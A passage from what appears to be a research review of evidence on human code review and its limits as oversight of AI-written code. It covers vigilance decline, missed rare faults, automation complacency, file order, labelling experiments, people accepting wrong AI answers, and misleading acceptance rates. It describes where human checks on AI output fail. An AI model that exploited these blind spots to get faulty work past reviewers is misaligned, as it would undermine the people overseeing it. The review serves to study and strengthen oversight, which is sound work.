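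They first looked at coverage, the share of a component's changes that went through review. Higher coverage went with fewer defects in all four models, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. Full coverage did not guarantee much. In Qt 5.0.0, reviewers had covered every change in 222 of the 254 components that later turned out to have defects. That sounds damning until one notices that 90% of all the components had full coverage. The study's counts allow a fairer comparison:

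| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 18% | 23% |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 11% | 35% |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 | 9% |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 16% | 4% |

These shares are unadjusted, and the ITK figures may reflect how much work each component received, since code that nobody changes seldom acquires new defects. The shares also don't match the regression results. In a direct comparison, fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects than the rest only in Qt 5.1.0, where the regression had shown no significant effect of coverage.

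McIntosh and colleagues then examined how much reviewers had participated in components with full review coverage. They left out VTK, which had too few such components. In all three remaining releases, components where more changes went in without discussion had more defects. Changes approved only by their own author predicted defects in Qt 5.0.0 but not in the other two releases.

The study's best-known estimate is that lax participation in review can add as many as five defects to a component. This estimate applies to Qt 5.0.0 components where authors alone approved at least 84% of the changes. The researchers rounded every fraction up, so a prediction of 4.1 defects would count as five.

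### Reading speed and the size of a change

The third sign of low participation that McIntosh and colleagues measured was hasty review, which they defined as approving a change faster than 200 lines an hour. They took this limit from Kemerer and Paulk's 2009 study of student projects at the Software Engineering Institute. According to McIntosh and colleagues, that study linked faster reviewing to lower-quality software. At 200 lines an hour, one of the 500-line diffs that Jain saw reviewers skimming would take two and a half hours. The reviewer in the earlier example, with 300 minutes a week, could read only 1,000 lines in that time.

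In the open-source projects, hasty review predicted defects in Qt 5.1.0 but not in Qt 5.0.0 or ITK. Lowering the limit to 100 lines an hour made little difference. The weak result may be due to how review speed was measured. The researchers knew only when an author uploaded a change and when somebody approved it, so a reviewer who ignored a change for three days and then skimmed it in two minutes would have counted as careful.

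Much of the industry's advice on the size of changes goes back to a study of code reviews at the networking company Cisco. The study recommends small changes and unhurried reading. SmartBear, which published it, sells code review software and so had a commercial interest in the subject. The advice is plausible, and the review-time model gives a reason for it, but records of ordinary reviews can make size and speed look more important than they are.

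A reviewer who finds two defects in every change, whatever its length, finds 20 per thousand lines in a 100-line change but only 4 per thousand in a 500-line change. The reviewer therefore seems to get worse as changes grow. Large changes may also contain more routine code, with fewer defects per line to find. Finding defects also slows a review, because the reviewer has to stop and write about each one, so slower reviews can turn up more defects even if reading slowly doesn't help. Experiments that give different reviewers the same code, including those on file order and working memory, avoid most of these problems.

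### Why the link with defects does not prove that effort worked

The findings about discussion and coverage present a similar difficulty, because the components that got little review also differed in other ways. In Qt 5.0.0, coverage was lowest in QtSerialPort, where none of the nine components exceeded 10%. Developers had built many of its basic features in a trial area with loose rules, before Qt adopted its review tool. The components with the least discussion included several that kept old programs running, and the team may have been paying less attention to these overall. Neglect can lead to both many defects and little discussion, so the lack of discussion may not have caused the defects.

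An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a project has 100 troubled components and 100 quiet ones. Defects appear in 40% of the troubled components and 10% of the quiet ones, and discussion makes no difference to either rate. If reviewers neglect 60 of the troubled components and 20 of the quiet ones, 26 of the 80 neglected components will have defects, or 33%. Among the 120 that were actively discussed, 24 will have defects, or 20%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that discussion prevents defects.

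Regression can correct for this if researchers have measured how troubled each component is and the measures don't overlap too much, but in these projects they overlap a great deal. When two measures rise and fall together, regression cannot separate their effects, so researchers drop one, and the results can depend on which one they drop.

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) found that this happens in practice. Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis from an extended version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), which had also linked reviewers' expertise to software quality. They used the original Qt data, then applied the same methods to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent influence of review changed from release to release and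 with the choice of variables. Models that left out review fitted the data as well or better. Past defects, by contrast, predicted later ones reliably. When Krutauz and colleagues discussed the results with McIntosh, he agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

They also built Bayesian networks, which map how all the measures depend on one another instead of relating each one separately to defects. These showed no direct link between review and later defects. Files with a history of defects tended to receive changes without discussion and to have more defects later, as in the invented example.

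The replication doesn't show that review is useless. None of these measures records whether a reviewer understood the code, since they count a long argument about formatting as participation but miss silent study. Adjusting for past defects may also hide some of the benefit, because poor review in one release could cause the defects that appear as "past" in the next. Careful review may sometimes look worse than it is if reviewers spend the most effort on changes they already consider risky. None of these studies assigned changes at random to careful or hasty review and followed them after release, as a convincing test would.

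### The baseline for AI-written work

Before AI, reviewers relied on more than their understanding of the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and notes that acceptance of pull requests was associated with the contributor's history, their membership of the project, the size of the change and its test results. Relationships between authors and reviewers also affected how long a review took. Reviewers could approve a familiar contributor's code faster without understanding it any better.

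About 14% of merged human-written changes in a sample of public projects had no review, according to the pull request data behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. The data run into 2026, so the figure describes human-written code more than the period before AI, but the share was steady over the period measured.

The older evidence supports a narrower claim than the one proponents make. Reviewers came to understand the code they reviewed, especially when they knew the files or could question the author. Large changes and fast reading probably reduced their understanding, although the evidence for that is weaker than the common advice suggests. Much borrowed code went into products without anyone understanding it, and programmers included some that they knew was unsafe.

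These historical baselines come from people who wrote or copied code at human speed. They cannot show how well people review AI-written work, but they set the standard for judging that review. Reviewers missed faults before AI, so missed faults in AI-written code do not alone show that a safeguard has weakened.

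## Reviewer fatigue and rare errors in the laboratory

The fatigue that people often blame for missed faults covers at least three effects that psychologists study separately. The vigilance decrement is a loss of attention during a long watch. The prevalence effect is that people miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are fresh. Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. A break might restore a reviewer's attention, but it would not make faults more common or reduce the reviewer's trust in the machine.

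### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected less the longer they watched, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. In his best-known laboratory test, people watched a clock and responded whenever the hand jumped. Later experiments found similar declines in many other tasks. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

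In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed studies of performance, brain activity and people's own reports, and concluded that watching for rare events is demanding work. Researchers had long assumed that it was easy and that people did it badly because they were understimulated. People became less engaged and more distressed as they monitored, and harder tasks made both changes larger. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a related theory, in which monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. If this is right, engineers who supervise an agent instead of doing the writing themselves are still doing hard work, though of a different kind.

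The vigilance decrement may matter less for code review than for radar. A radar operator who looks away can miss a signal for good, whereas code stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks and medical images. Reviewers can also choose when to stop for the day. The clock test is a better model for someone watching an agent's actions scroll past. Even there the comparison is loose, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cautions that many vigilance tasks are duller than office work.

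### Why rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in cluttered images that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. The searchers could look at each image for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment in 2007 with 20 people looking for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Applied to 1,000 images, the miss rates of the two groups give these numbers:

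| Images with a target | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% (50 targets) | 4% (20 targets) |
| 100 | 19% (19 targets) | 10% (10 targets) |
| 20 | 31% (6 targets) | 10% (2 targets) |

By making errors rarer, a more reliable AI system could make the remaining ones harder to catch. The share of targets that people missed tripled as targets became rarer. The total number missed still fell, from 50 to about 6, so the effect doesn't justify choosing a less reliable system, but human review becomes less dependable. If a company tested its reviewers on a batch in which half the changes were faulty, they might catch 90% of the faults. The company would then expect them to miss 2 of every 20 faults in ordinary work, when they could miss 6.

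Fleck and Mitroff thought the effect came mostly from hasty key presses. When people could correct their answers, they often did, and rarity then made no significant difference. They had apparently noticed the target just after answering "absent". They had 1,400 images to search and spent less than three seconds on each, on average. A person approving an agent's permission requests in quick succession might make similar slips. Code reviewers usually take longer over each decision and can withdraw an approval before the merge.

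Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists would make such mistakes, because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 healthy ones into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

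The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the clinic's higher miss rate, because the readers did better in the laboratory even though the session lasted about three hours. But they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, which may have made them more willing to report a possible cancer. Evans and colleagues could not avoid this problem, because raising the cancer rate in a real clinic to 50% would have revealed the experiment.

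Another medical study, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. But the wider evidence supports the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, or how well people can tell a target from a harmless item, from the amount of evidence people demand before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people demand much more evidence. In code review, this would mean that a reviewer notices an unusual line but assumes it is fine because the previous 50 unusual lines were fine.

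The mammogram results fit this explanation only partly. The standard model predicts that if the radiologists had merely demanded more evidence in the clinic, their false alarm rate would have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it fell only to 20%. The gap may be due to chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but the radiologists may also have looked less carefully.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest why people might look less carefully. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and, after a quarter of the images, asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. People may therefore miss rare targets partly because the search is dull, which would overlap with the vigilance decrement. The evidence depends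 on self-reported lapses, and searching 1,420 images for a letter is duller than reviewing most code.

A particular kind of fault can also be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches missing error handling may therefore still overlook a kind of security flaw they have never encountered in practice.

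Like the hard-to-read fonts, forcing people to answer more slowly took up their time without improving their judgement. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven ways Wolfe's team tried to help people find rare targets, including slower answers and having two people search together. The only one that worked was showing people bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. It also increased false alarms.

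Search experiments leave out much of what makes code review difficult. The searchers knew what a tool or a T looked like, but a fault in code may look normal until the reviewer works out what the code does. However, reviewers can also run the program, which may turn a hidden fault into an obvious failure. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned the result after every answer. Reviewers seldom find out at once whether an approval was right, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect in ordinary work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Reviewers probably become less likely to catch a fault as faults get rarer, though there is no reason to expect them to miss exactly 30% of rare faults. Professional experience may not protect them, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

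### Trusting a machine that is usually right

The prevalence effect could arise with any reliable author, human or machine, but automation complacency and automation bias depend on the person's relationship with the machine. The main review of the subject, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats complacency and bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

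Complacency appears when people's other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. Someone who only monitors an automated system has less reason to neglect it. An engineer who supervises an agent while answering messages and writing code works under the conditions in which the review found complacency.

A code reviewer with automation bias might overlook a security flaw because an AI reviewer did not flag it, or accept the AI's suggested fix for code that already worked.

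Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Telling engineers to check AI-written code carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a second reviewer may not help much if both reviewers rely on the same tool.

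It can still be sensible to check a reliable machine less. In the review-time example, a reviewer let fewer faults through by concentrating on the riskiest changes, and an agent's routine work might need less scrutiny if its record there is good. Complacency is a mistake only when people check less than the risk justifies, and it is often impossible to tell from records of their behaviour whether they are doing so. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that repeat reviewers approved more of agents' changes over time and commented less, but the agents may also have improved.

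### File order, memory and size in code review

Experiments on code review provide more direct evidence about it than studies of radar screens and X-rays. Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether file order affects which faults people find. They had 106 people, most of them software developers, review a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. Unknown to the participants, the first and last files each contained a fault, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half the group.

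One fault was in code that calculated a customer's discount. According to the documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave no discount to those at level 2. The fault was found by 34 of 56 people (61%) when this file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The researchers report this as 64% lower odds, which sounds larger than the fall of 25 percentage points in the share of people who found it.

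The other fault was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program charge British customers twice the correct shipping cost. Of the people who saw this file first, 52% found the fault, compared with 43% of those who saw it last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The file's position clearly affected whether people found one fault, but it may not have affected whether they found this one.

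Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention fades as reviewers move down the list or that working memory, which holds information during a task, fills up. Their experiment did not measure either, and some participants may have decided they had done enough. Most participants did not think a file's position had affected them, so reviewers may not notice the problem in their own work.

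Even in this short change, 30 of the 106 reviewers found neither fault, although the researchers had already excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. None of the code came from an AI system, and the participants did not have to review dozens of other changes that day.

In 2019 Tobias Baum and colleagues tested whether working memory was related to reviewers' performance. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, people with greater working memory capacity were better at finding "delocalised" defects, which a reviewer can recognise only by combining pieces of code that lie far apart. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other defects. Baum's team also found that reviewers were less effective on larger changes. Spinellis expects reviewers of AI-written code to miss routines that duplicate existing ones. These results suggest why such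 duplicates could be hard to catch, since each copy looks fine by itself and the reviewer has to remember the other.

Project records offer weaker support. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Later bug fixes changed 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The difference is small, and pull request size may explain some of it, because a file can be thirtieth only in a pull request with at least 30 files. Pull requests with about ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, lower even than smaller ones. A change to only two files may give a reviewer too little context.

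### Mental load when AI is involved

Researchers have begun to measure mental effort directly while people work with AI. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites two studies relevant to reviewing. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that knowing where code came from changed people's mental workload while they checked AI-written code. Elfares and colleagues (2025) showed that eye movements can reveal developers' mental load as they try to understand such code.

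An experiment from November 2026 suggests that people may not notice the extra load. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each 30 to 70 lines long. The students could ask Google's AI system Gemini for help with half of the pieces. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed, and the students responded by pressing a button on one finger. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention, so a longer delay indicates a higher mental load.

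The students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had access to AI, but they did not rate the work as any harder. The researchers excluded moments when students were typing, because typing itself would have delayed their button presses. Students still reacted about 7% more slowly in the quiz afterwards, without AI. Many said they read as usual, but some skimmed the code or read Gemini's explanation instead.

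The researchers wrote the code themselves, so the result concerns AI that explains code. Students scored close to full marks with or without help, so the experiment could not show whether the extra load impaired their understanding or whether AI would have helped with harder code. The tasks were also too short to show the effects of a day of reviewing. To measure those, researchers would need to plant faults in AI-written changes throughout the day and compare how many faults reviewers catch in the morning and in the afternoon. They would also need to keep the fault rate constant so that an effect of rarity is not mistaken for fatigue.

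## Experiments on people judging AI-written code and text

AI-written code may be smoother, longer or more complicated than a colleague's, and the reviewer may know that an AI system wrote it. If reviewers miss more faults in such code, any of these differences could be the reason. Experimenters can separate their effects by changing one difference and keeping the others fixed. Several have started with the easiest difference to change, the label that tells reviewers who wrote the code.

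### Human and AI labels on the same code

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is an edit suggested in reply to a reviewer's comment. GitHub and similar sites let people accept such an edit with one click. Each developer saw either simple or complex code, with the revision labeled as written by a human or by AI. Some revisions were correct and others were not, so the researchers could count wrongly accepted revisions separately from wrongly rejected ones.

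The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, whether the code was simple or complex. This counts against the idea that reviewers accept faulty code simply because a machine wrote it. It is weaker evidence about automation complacency, because seeing a label in one session doesn't give people long experience with a reliable machine.

Labelling code as AI-assisted may also have little effect on reviewers' opinions of it and its author, at least among people who use AI themselves. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the author was described as a junior or a principal engineer and whether the author was said to have used AI.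 Disclosing AI use lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, a difference that could easily be chance, while the senior title raised them by 0.18. Engineers also rated the same code as more readable and more secure when its author had the senior title.

Some engineers may have overlooked the AI label, which appeared in a short message accompanying the code. At least a few noticed it, since 28 of 238 written responses to AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 responses to the other code. The experiment measured ratings and comments but did not count how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. Of these measures, the number of comments comes closest to showing how carefully engineers examined the code, and neither label changed it.

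Earlier experiments did find a penalty for AI. In 2020, Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, while tracking their eyes and scanning their brains. The students accepted those labelled as a machine's less often, but Rahman and colleagues note that the association was small and that the "machine" was an automated repair tool from before modern language models. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. This is consistent with the Microsoft result, since 97.8% of the engineers there used AI to write code, and the penalty may fade as more reviewers use AI.

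The penalty may last longer elsewhere. Schilke and Reimann, whose work Butler and colleagues also summarise, ran thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. People had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, even if only for proofreading.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether reviewers would change their choice of patch if told that a human had written one of the options. They analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who each chose between two patches for each of four real security flaws. GPT-4o had written one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two and let them choose again. Participants showed some tendency to switch to the supposedly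 human patch, and a few admitted to the bias, but most ignored the information.

Telling people that code came from AI may still help if they act on it. In a 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues, 28 participants checked and repaired AI-written code, and only some of them knew where it came from. Those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better, according to Rahman and colleagues. The sample was small. Repairing code is also harder to do without reading it than accepting or rejecting an edit, which might explain why the label mattered in this experiment and not in the one by Singh and colleagues.

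All these experiments kept the code the same and changed only the label saying who wrote it, so they cannot show whether the qualities of AI-written code mislead reviewers. Proponents of the claim about review friction worry mostly about those qualities, and they would expect polished code to make reviewers less careful whatever its label.

### Complex code and false acceptance

Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of the code. Developers who reviewed complex code accepted incorrect revisions more often than those who reviewed simple code. The difference was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect may still be small.

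Reviewers here approved faulty edits more often when the surrounding code was complex. If demanding code automatically made people more careful, they should have approved fewer. This need not conflict with proponents' fear that reviewers approve code because it is easy to read, since the effort that code demands can differ from the effort that a reviewer makes. The hard-to-read fonts similarly failed to improve reasoning, although complex code also makes the fault harder to find.

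The two dangers can also occur together. An agent's change might have clear names, tidy comments and a familiar style but complicated logic. The reviewer would then have to work hard to follow the logic, and the tidy appearance would give them a reason to stop reading. An experiment that varies only complexity cannot measure how much the appearance adds to the danger.

Singh and colleagues found no reliable sign that the effect of complexity depended on whether an edit was labeled as human or AI, so a complicated edit from a colleague should be about as risky as an equally complicated one from an agent. On this evidence, AI would raise the false acceptance rate if it made the typical change more complex, and lower it if it made the change simpler.

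### What people like in a patch

In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, participants chose between patches that all compiled and passed the relevant tests. Before choosing, they rated how well they understood each patch and how likely it was to work. The researchers then estimated how each rating affected the choice when the others stayed the same.

A patch rated one point higher on "I understand how this patch removes the security vulnerability" had 2.5 times the odds of being chosen, and a one-point advantage in people's belief that the patch actually removed the vulnerability multiplied the odds by 2.1. People's sense of understanding therefore predicted their choices even after accounting for their belief that the patch worked, as we would expect if reviewers treat that sense as evidence. The experiment did not test whether people who said they understood a patch could explain it,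 so their sense of understanding may also have been accurate.

In their written reasons, participants mentioned security in 45% of answers and ease of understanding in 36%. A few described a conflict between the two. One found the second patch easier to understand but chose the first, because only the first checked the file name. Iannone and colleagues conclude that people prefer readable code but that readability is not the deciding factor. This offers some reassurance that polish alone does not win reviewers over, but participants were comparing two patches side by side. The comparison can draw attention to a missing check, and a reviewer with only one patch has nothing to compare it with.

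The professionals gave a different balance of reasons:

| Reason given for the choice | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 49% | 27% |
| Ease of understanding | 34% | 43% |

The researchers suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were correct because they knew the patches had passed their tests, and so focused on other qualities. Tests miss some faults, and if the researchers are right, a passing result also leads experienced reviewers to pay less attention to correctness. But the professionals' figures come from only 56 answers by 14 people, and people may describe their reasons inaccurately.

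The participants were probably more attentive than some everyday reviewers, because the researchers excluded people who failed most of a set of simple questions, such as how many methods a patch contained. This removed 26 of the 119 people who had given permission to use their responses. In a company, people who read that carelessly can still approve changes.

The two patches in each pair differed in logic, comments, structure and error handling, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of readability. Participants said the number of changed lines influenced them less than readability or comments, but they never compared a short and a long version of the same patch.

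### When the AI is wrong

Outside code, researchers can more easily give people wrong answers on purpose and measure the harm. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They gave people seven problems with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

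People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time, so they rejected about one wrong answer in five.

The 79.8% false acceptance rate overstates how much harm the assistant did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time, so many who accepted a wrong answer would have made the same error anyway. The fall of 14 percentage points in accuracy measures the harm better, although it includes problems on which people never consulted the assistant.

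Using the assistant wasn't a bad idea either. If people behaved the same way regardless of its accuracy, access to it would improve their overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Current AI systems do far better than that on such puzzles. The experiment is more worrying for oversight than for everyday use, because a person who relies on a good assistant can get more answers right and still be bad at catching its mistakes.

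The assistant also made people more confident. Average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 with the assistant and 65.3 without it, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Only part of the increase was justified. The assistant was right about half the time, so its users got about 51% of the problems right, some 5 points more than people working alone, but their confidence was about 12 points higher.

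A second experiment tested time pressure, which matters if AI leaves reviewers with less time for each change. All 485 participants had the assistant, except on one randomly placed problem, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. The table compares accuracy on that unaided problem with the accuracy of people who consulted the assistant at least twice:

| Time allowed | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
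|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |

Time pressure made everyone less accurate, but it did not make people defer more. They followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time under pressure and 74.6% without it. Deference was already so common that time pressure may have had little room to increase it. The frequent users had chosen to consult the assistant, so they may differ from the other participants in ways that affect their accuracy. For example, they trusted AI more.

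In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. This reduced cognitive surrender but did not eliminate it. Code reviewers seldom get such quick feedback.

Wrong AI advice led people to worse decisions even before today's chatbots. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on reducing the carbohydrates in meals, people without AI did better than people with it when the AI's prediction was wrong, even if the design made people think before accepting its advice. Wrong advice may also make people less willing to admit uncertainty, an effect that *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports even when people had an incentive to be accurate.

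Rahman and colleagues recount that Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The security finding depended on the code that an early assistant suggested, and newer systems write different code, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The confidence finding has held up better, since Shaw and Nave saw something similar with a later model and a different task. Perry's team varied access to the assistant, which changed who wrote the code, how good it was and how finished it looked, all at once. Their participants were also writing code, not approving someone else's.

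Shaw and Nave isolated correctness more cleanly by giving right and wrong answers the same kind of confident explanation. They showed that people often fail to tell right answers from wrong ones when the presentation doesn't help. They suspect that fluent answers encourage surrender, but they did not test this, because the style of explanation did not vary.

A person arguing for something false may give the reader a hint that it is false. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers assigned human and AI persuaders positions to defend, including false ones. The humans conceded in 39 of 614 conversations, often in their first message. GPT-5 conceded in none of 702. GPT-4.5, used earlier in the experiments, had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood on the same topics. The researchers think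 the newer model may follow instructions better. The result suggests that a reviewer who questions an AI system should not count on it to hesitate when it is wrong, but it does not show that an agent would defend its own faulty code, because the researchers told GPT-5 to defend these positions.

### The same fault in rough and polished code

These experiments support part of the claim about review friction. People often accept wrong answers from AI, become overconfident, and approve more faulty edits when code is complex. The evidence that an AI label makes reviewers careless is weak. But none of the experiments gave some reviewers a fault in rough code and others the same fault in polished code, which would test the central worry that fluent output makes faults easier to miss.

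*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) comes closer than most because it examines whether comments affect programmers' adoption of AI-generated JavaScript. But adopting code is different from catching its faults, and comments do more than make code look finished. In the file-order experiment, reviewers needed the documentation to recognise the discount fault as a mistake, so some kinds of polish may help people find faults.

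A better experiment would vary only features such as naming, layout and the smoothness of the description, and keep the logic, fault, length and stated purpose the same. It would also record how long people spent reading, because polish could do harm in two ways that produce the same final score. In the review-time model, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a change misses 47% of faults. That figure rises to 61% if the reviewer stops after 10 minutes because the change looks polished, or if the reviewer still spends 15 minutes but polish makes each fault take 50% longer to find. Protecting reviewers' time would help in the first case, but in the second they would need better ways of finding faults, such as running the code on unusual inputs.

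Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose reviewers catch the fault 60% of the time in rough code and 50% of the time in polished code. With one fault per reviewer, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total would be about twice that of Singh and colleagues' study, but fewer people would be enough if each reviewed several changes, as the Microsoft engineers did.

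## What acceptance rates show

Companies that make coding tools already record how often people accept AI-written work, on a far larger scale than any experiment. A high rate can occur without rubber-stamping, and a low one without care, partly because different tools count different things.

### What counts as an acceptance

For autocomplete, the acceptance rate is the share of all suggestions shown that programmers accept. Programmers did not ask for most of these suggestions, and each one they ignore by typing on lowers the rate. For an agent's changes, the usual equivalent is the share of its pull requests that a project merges. A pull request can contain hundreds of lines, and reviewers can ask for revisions before they decide, so the merged version may differ greatly from the agent's first submission.

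A permission prompt asks whether an agent may do something, such as run a command. Approving it allows the action but does not commit anyone to keeping the result. The number of prompts also depends on the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Gemini CLI ask before writing to a project's files, whereas Codex and Cursor do not. The same person supervising the same work could therefore have a different approval rate in each tool. A 30% acceptance rate for autocomplete and a 90% approval rate for permission prompts would not show that people review autocomplete more carefully.

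Some widely quoted figures are not acceptance rates. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, repeats a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. This figure is AI's share of the code that engineers approved. It excludes the AI code they rejected, which could be almost none or most of what the AI wrote.

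### The same rate from good and bad reviewers

Let w be the share of items that are wrong, f the share of right items that a reviewer rejects, and m the share of wrong items that the reviewer accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. The acceptance rate A adds up the right items and the wrong items that get through:

A = (1 − w)(1 − f) + w·m

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are wrong, so w = 0.1. A perfect reviewer (f = 0, m = 0) approves only the 900 right items, an acceptance rate of 90%. A reviewer who approves nine items in ten without looking (f = 0.1, m = 0.9) approves 810 right items and 90 wrong ones, which is also 90%, so the acceptance rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two reviewers.

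If the share of wrong items is known, the acceptance rate limits how many of them a reviewer could have caught. For example, if 25% of items are wrong and a reviewer rejects only 10% of all items, at least 60% of the wrong ones were accepted. But the records that tools collect seldom include the share of items that are wrong.

Changes in the acceptance rate are just as ambiguous, because it rises both when the AI makes fewer mistakes and when people stop checking. When mistakes are rare, checking barely affects the rate. If one item in 1,000 is wrong, the rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points when a reviewer goes from catching none of the wrong items to catching all of them.

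### Autocomplete and the METR trial

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched survey answers from 2,047 GitHub Copilot users to four weeks of usage records. On average, each user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, or 27%. Ten minutes after acceptance, 382 of the 504 were still mostly unchanged. Users had deleted or substantially rewritten the other quarter, so they did some of their checking after accepting the code.

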